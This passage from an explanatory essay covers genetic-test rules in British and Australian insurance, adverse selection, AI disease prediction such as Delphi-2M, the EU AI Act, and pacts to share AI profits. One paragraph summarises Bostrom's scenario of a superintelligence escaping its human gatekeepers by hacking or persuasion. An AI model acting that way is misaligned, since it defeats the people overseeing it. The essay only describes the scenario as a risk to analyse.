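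That puts weight on the line between predictive and diagnostic tests. In a government consultation with 57 responses, most people thought they could apply the definitions, but over 70% said that some tests would leave them unsure. The UK government plans four actions before the next review in 2028:

- Ask a group of experts to review the two definitions.
- Amend the Code to make clear that research and ethical concerns count when an insurer applies to add a condition.
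- Rewrite the consumer guide to explain how such applications work and why Huntington's disease is on the list.
- Gather evidence on whether worries about insurance put people off testing or research.

### Australia

Australia also began with a voluntary agreement. From 2019, life insurers promised not to ask for genetic results for cover below certain limits, including A$500,000 for death and A$200,000 for critical illness, according to Regulation Tomorrow. In 2023, researchers at Monash University reported that genetic discrimination was continuing and that fear of it was deterring people from getting tested. The government decided on a ban.

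Australia's Parliament approved the ban on 1 April 2026 in an Act called *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance)* for short, and the ban took effect on 8 October. The Act makes it an offence for an insurer to seek or use "protected genetic information" when deciding whether to offer life insurance, or on what terms. The term covers test results and whether an applicant or a blood relative has taken a test, plans to take one or has been advised to. An applicant who withholds this information has not misled the insurer. The MP Sophie Scamps told Parliament, in *second reading amendment on the genetic testing bill*, that life insurance here includes disability, critical illness and income protection policies.

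Prosecutors do not have to prove that the insurer intended to break the rule, or that the information affected its decision. The criminal fine is 60 penalty units, the units in which Australian law sets fines. The civil penalty is 5,000 units, and *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (Cueto, 2026) gives a maximum of A$1.65 million. Companies, which include most insurers, face a higher civil penalty than individuals, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Introduction*. Customers can complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, according to *Brokers take note as AFCA gains power to hear genetic testing complaints* (Libatique, 2026).

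Insurers can still ask about family history and about diagnosed diseases, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. Someone whose mother had Huntington's disease can therefore pay more. Australian private health insurers, by contrast, cannot vary premiums or refuse cover because of a person's health or genes, according to BioNews, although they can impose waiting periods for existing conditions. The public Medicare system also pays for much of the country's care.

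The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Key issues* records a warning from the Financial Advice Association Australia that the ban puts no limit on how much cover people with worrying results can buy, and that other policyholders would pay for their claims. For this reason, Prince suggested to NCOIL a monetary limit as a compromise, which would protect most families while preventing the very large purchases that could do insurers the most damage. One American projection of a 12% rise in premiums assumed that three quarters of people with a positive result would buy ten times the average amount of cover, an assumption Prince considers unrealistic.

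The ban had been in force for only two months by early December 2026, too short a time to show any effect on claims. The government must review it every five years, checking for unintended consequences and whether people feel reasonably certain about how insurers can use their results. Insurers need not remove existing surcharges unless they and the customer change the policy. Jane Tiller, a genetics researcher at Monash, told the Senate committee that this left people who had honestly declared a bad result with a poor choice between continuing to pay the surcharge and applying again at an older age.

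### Volunteering good results

Britain and Australia both let applicants benefit from good genetic test results. A British insurer may use a volunteered result that offsets a bad family history, usually to lower the premium. An Australian insurer may use a result it did not request if the customer consents in writing and nobody covered by the policy is worse off. In most American states, insurers can use both good and bad results, and Rickard said that a person who tests negative for a mutation that runs in the family could get a significantly better rate.

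These exceptions are humane, but they partly lift the veil because, as in the invented market, insurers can treat silence as a bad sign. The more people take the test, the worse the sign. Suppose 100 people each have a parent with Huntington's disease, and 50 of them carry the mutation. If 20 take the test, about ten get good news and show it. The other 90 include all 50 carriers, so their average chance of carrying the mutation is 56% rather than 50%. If 80 take the test, 40 show good results and the chance among the remaining 60 is 83%, and if all 100 take it, everyone who stays silent is a carrier.

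As non-carriers left the family-history group, claims per person would rise among those who remained, and an insurer could charge them more without asking who had taken a test. Nothing in the British Code or the Australian Act clearly prevents this. People who had never taken a test would then pay more because others had, and some might take one just to avoid the surcharge.

For now this mainly affects people with a known disease in the family, because the British exception covers only results that offset a bad family history. The Australian exception is wider and could include a good polygenic index. But an insurer that advertised a discount for good scores would probably break the law, because the Act also forbids offering incentives for genetic information.

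Insurers might also infer a bad result from an applicant's medical care, such as unusually frequent cancer scans. The Australian Human Rights Commission asked Parliament to ban such inferences explicitly, but the Act as passed contains no such clause.

Florida avoids the problem of silence because a good result cannot lower anyone's premium. This disadvantages people like those in Schlager's example. If a mother carries a known mutation and her daughter tests negative for it, the daughter's risk is about average. But a Florida insurer that charges the daughter more because of her family history cannot use her test result to lower the premium.

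### Fear of testing

Supporters of bans often argue that people avoid useful tests because they fear insurers. The UK government acknowledges that the British evidence for this is anecdotal. Australian doctors and patients have told similar stories for over 20 years. *Issues and problems*, from a 2003 inquiry by the Australian Law Reform Commission, records that some health professionals advised patients to buy life insurance before taking a test. This was an informal version of Tabarrok's proposal that everyone buy genetic insurance before being tested.

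Researchers have also measured the fear, with very different results. BioNews reports on a survey of people who signed up for DNA Screen, an Australian programme, and then dropped out. More than half gave insurance as a reason. Prince cites an American study in which 13% of those who declined genome sequencing mentioned discrimination. Rickard cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than 0.1% of respondents gave life insurance, unprompted, as a reason for being reluctant to take a test their doctor recommended.

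These figures do not directly conflict. The first two describe people who had already dropped out or declined, so they cannot show what share of the public avoids testing. The third depends on whether people thought of life insurance unprompted, and on how many of them had ever been advised by a doctor to take a test. People with a position to defend brought all three figures into the debate.

A study of families with bowel cancer in the Australian state of Victoria is more informative because it measured what people did. The proportion who declined testing more than doubled when researchers told them how it could affect their insurance, according to evidence in the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's report. So the warning can change decisions, at least in families with good reason to take the test. The fear had some basis, since industry research from 2021 found that about 10% of people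 who disclosed a genetic result got worse terms or no cover.

In *How is the trade-off between adverse selection and discrimination risk affected by genetic testing?* (2019), the economists David Bardey, Philippe De Donder and César Mantilla compared two rules using a theoretical model and experiments. Under a "disclosure duty", people who take a test must show insurers the result and risk a high premium. Under a "consent law", they can hide a bad result, which produces adverse selection. Few people took the test under the disclosure duty. More did so under the consent law, and the share grew as adverse selection became more severe. Adverse selection raises the premium for people who show no result, so a good result is worth more to those who can show one. But severe adverse selection also increased the share of people who were better off under the disclosure duty.

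The British and Australian rules are closer to the consent law. If the experiments are a good guide, these rules should encourage testing, but partly by letting people with good results leave the pool. Such experiments also leave out much of what matters to patients, such as dread of the disease and the chance to prevent it.

### Who knows and who pays

The table classes each system by who can use a healthy person's predictive result and who pays for the extra risk it reveals.

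| System | Who can use the result | Who pays for the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| US health insurance | The buyer | Other customers, employers and taxpayers |
| US life insurance in most states | Buyer and insurer | The person at risk |
| Life insurance in Florida | The buyer | Other policyholders |
| UK National Health Service | The patient, but it does not affect cost | Taxpayers |
| UK life insurance | The buyer, who may show a good result; also the insurer for Huntington's above £500,000 | Other policyholders, except where the insurer may use the result |
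| Australian private health insurance | The buyer | Other customers and taxpayers |
| Australian life insurance | The buyer, who may show a good result | Other policyholders |

In every row for life insurance, applicants may still pay extra because of their family history. Most American states accept the unveiling hazard for life insurance, since a bad result can raise the recipient's premium. Florida, Britain and Australia accept some information asymmetry to avoid that. Other policyholders then subsidize people at high risk, but they can stop buying insurance if it becomes too expensive. Taxpayers, who help fund health care in all three countries, cannot opt out as easily.

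## What the insurance case says about AI

Bostrom's 2011 paper discusses AI but doesn't connect it to insurance or the unveiling hazard, so applying that hazard to AI is an inference from the paper. Bostrom defines an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a risk that comes mainly from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from the machinery it first controls. He imagines a superintelligence that can only exchange text with human gatekeepers and escapes by hacking or by persuading them. He also lists AI among "development hazards", where progress in a field creates dangerous new capabilities, as nuclear physics did.

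Still, the inference is reasonable. AI could predict which people will fall ill, as a genetic test does. People also know little yet about who will gain most from AI, and that ignorance might help them agree to share the gains.

### Predicting disease without a genetic test

In its March 2026 review of the insurance Code, the UK government wrote that AI can make "highly accurate health predictions" from existing data, even without genetic tests. It gave no figures but cited the Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Predicting* (2024). *Predicting* is mainly about using AI to estimate disease risk from a person's DNA, and found scientists divided over how accurate such estimates can become.

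Delphi-2M is a better test of the government's claim because it uses no genetic data. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues built it by adapting GPT-2, an early language model (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). Just as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it, Delphi-2M predicts a person's next diagnosis, and the time until it, from their earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases.

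One measure of Delphi-2M's accuracy uses pairs of people of the same sex and similar age, only one of whom later develops a disease, and counts how often the model gives that person the higher risk. Random guessing would be right half the time. Delphi-2M is right about 76% of the time, averaged across diseases, and about 70% of the time when predicting ten years ahead. When Shmatko and colleagues tested it on 1.93 million Danes without retraining it, it was right 67% of the time.

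The model predicts cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, but it predicts diabetes less well than a single blood marker. In simulations of people's health from the age of 60, it got about 17% of diagnoses right in the first year and less than 14% twenty years later, whereas predictions based on age and sex alone got 12–13% right. "Highly accurate" is therefore too strong a description of this model, at least over the decades that a life insurance policy may last.

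An insurer needs only to sort its customers into groups with different average risks, not to know who will fall ill. The results of Azevedo and colleagues suggest that even a modest predictor can endanger a market. Shmatko and colleagues did not study insurance prices, so we can't estimate the size of the effect from their results. Their model, Delphi-2M, has only 2.2 million parameters, and they found that more data improved it. They say it would be fairly simple to add blood tests, prescriptions, genomes and readings from wearable devices.

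### Who holds the prediction

A person who takes a genetic test usually sees the result before any insurer does. With a model like Delphi-2M, the insurer may see the prediction first, because applicants already hand over much of the medical history the model needs.

If the law bars insurers from using such models but anyone can run one on their own records, the danger is adverse selection. If insurers can use them too, that danger shrinks but the cross-subsidy ends.

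AI also makes it more likely that only insurers will know buyers' risks. In the invented market, someone in the 30% group who thinks she faces the average risk of 14% will pay at most $21,000 for cover. An insurer that knows her true risk quotes her $30,000. She may think this is poor value and go without, although she would pay up to $45,000 if she knew her true risk. She will buy only if she realises that the quote means her risk is higher than she thought. Once buyers learn to infer their risk from prices, both they and the insurers know the risks.

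One insurer might be enough to start this. While everyone is paying $14,000, a company with a good model could offer the 2% group cover for $13,000, which is still far more than their average claims of $2,000. Its rivals would be left with customers who pay $14,000 but cost an average of $20,000 each, so they would have to raise their prices or get a model of their own. Pooling can therefore end even if no insurer set out to end it.

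The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics expect genomic prediction to appeal to health insurers because it can be applied to everyone. They also think British equality law would seldom stop insurers from using it, since a bad score need not correlate with race, sex or any other protected characteristic. Insurers might use scores to set conditions as well as prices, such as offering a person with a bad score affordable cover only if she changes her diet or exercises more. This could prevent some disease, but the people with the worst scores would have to do the most, and those with little money or time would find it hardest.

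### Why a ban on genetic results may not be enough

The British Code and the Australian Act cover only genetic tests, so they don't apply to a forecast based on past diagnoses and smoking habits. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics want a law against using predictive genetic or genomic results in any kind of insurance, but it wouldn't cover such a forecast either.

Extending the ban to every prediction about health would be difficult, because underwriting consists of such predictions. An insurer that charges smokers more is predicting their health. Forbidding all such predictions would end medical underwriting, as the Affordable Care Act did for individual health policies, and the market might then need subsidies like the Act's. A ban on AI predictions alone would require lawmakers to distinguish AI from ordinary statistics.

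Data protection law offers another route. British law, like EU law, gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's health, but it is unclear whether this category includes someone's education, social habits or fitness tracker readings. An EU working group once interpreted the category so broadly that it could cover almost any personal data. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics propose a narrower definition, under which data would count only if they reveal something about health, either on their own or in combination with a few other facts. This would make the law clearer, but it could exclude predictions that combine many weak clues, which AI is good at making.

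### The European Union's rules

The EU regulates the models directly. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess or price individual people's risks in life and health insurance, according to *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. The requirements for high-risk systems include data governance, testing, documentation, monitoring and human oversight. The law firm Hogan Lovells says insurers using these systems must also assess how the systems affect fundamental rights.

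These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council approved a delay to 2 December 2027 (datenrecht.ch, *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, 2026). When the Commission proposed the delay, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that people could pay higher premiums because of their predicted health, without knowing or consenting.

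It is also unsettled which models count as high-risk. The Actuarial Association of Europe argues in *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025) that the traditional statistical models actuaries use should not be high-risk by default, because people can interpret them and professionals oversee them. The Commission has since published draft guidelines, which Hadjistyllis says in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act.

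Controls of this kind could catch some faults. Delphi-2M, for example, predicts septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who have any other hospital data as for people who have none. Shmatko and colleagues think some associations like this reflect gaps in the UK Biobank's records rather than disease. An insurer that used the model without checking for such faults could charge people more because of how the database was compiled.

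But high-risk status under the AI Act does not forbid insurers from charging people according to their risk. An accurate, unbiased and well-documented model could meet every requirement and still end the cross-subsidy more thoroughly than a bad model would. The Act can reduce the harm from wrong predictions without removing the unveiling hazard, which comes from correct ones.

### Sharing the gains before anyone knows who will win

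Bostrom's point about rich people and the safety net could also apply to AI. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take away their income have a selfish reason to support sharing the gains, and those who turn out to be winners will lose that reason. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the 2020 report *The Windfall Clause* both propose agreeing in advance to share the gains.

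An invented example shows why the timing matters. Ten companies each have an equal chance of being the one that makes $1 trillion from AI. They consider a pact that would split half of the winner's money equally among all ten, itself included. The winner would end up with $550 billion and each of the others with $50 billion. Every company can expect $100 billion on average with or without the pact, but the pact reduces the risk, so a cautious company would sign.

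Now suppose it becomes clear that one company has a 90% chance of winning. It can expect $900 billion without the pact and $500 billion with it, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

If the money goes to the public instead, the companies are no longer insuring each other. A promise to give away half of the trillion costs each company an average of $50 billion when their chances are equal, and costs the favourite $450 billion once it knows it is ahead. Ignorance makes the promise cheaper but still not profitable, so a purely selfish company would need another reason to sign, such as a better reputation or the hope of avoiding stricter laws. The veil argument works better for countries or individual citizens, because they could be among those who receive the money.

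The ignorance is also uneven. Companies and countries that are already ahead know they have a better chance of winning, just as some people know from their family history that they are at higher risk before they take any genetic test. The result is adverse selection again, because those with little chance of winning will be the keenest to join the pact and the likely winners will be the most reluctant.

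Enforcement is a more serious problem. An insurer collects premiums before anyone knows who will need to claim, and a customer who stays healthy cannot ask for her money back. Tabarrok's genetic insurance works the same way. A promise to share AI profits, however, falls due only after the winner is known, when the winner has the most to gain from breaking it and may be rich or powerful enough to get away with doing so.

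One answer is for companies to give the public shares now, so that it already owns part of any later profits. This would be harder to agree on than a promise, because companies would give up something of value immediately, but it would leave less to enforce later. The shares would still protect the public only while courts could enforce property rights against the winner, and courts might be unable to do so if the winner were a government.

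### Risk predictions and weapon designs

Bostrom's paper also describes a very different danger posed by genetic information. He points out that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and other lethal pathogens are in the public domain, while the machines that make DNA are getting better and easier to obtain. This danger comes from what a reader could do with the information, so withholding it can help. It doesn't always, because a capable developer may need only the general idea, and clumsy secrecy can signal that an idea is worth pursuing.

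Knowing that a woman has a 30% chance of serious illness gives a reader no comparable power. The prediction costs her money if her premium depends on her own risk, but it need not if taxes pay for her treatment or the state evens out premiums as Rees proposed. She can use it to decide whether to be screened, and nobody has to hide it or stop researchers from improving it. In a footnote to their report, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics similarly write that if people know their own risks, the only real solution is to make insurance compulsory or stop using insurance to pay for health care.

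The contrast has exceptions. An employer could use a health prediction to turn down a job applicant, and keeping it private would protect her. Better vaccines and treatments can also make a pathogen's genome less dangerous even if it is public. But a vaccine has to work against whatever an attacker makes, and it may arrive too late. An insurance scheme faces no such opponent. A government that changes how people pay for care can remove most of the financial harm from all health predictions at once, including those from future models.
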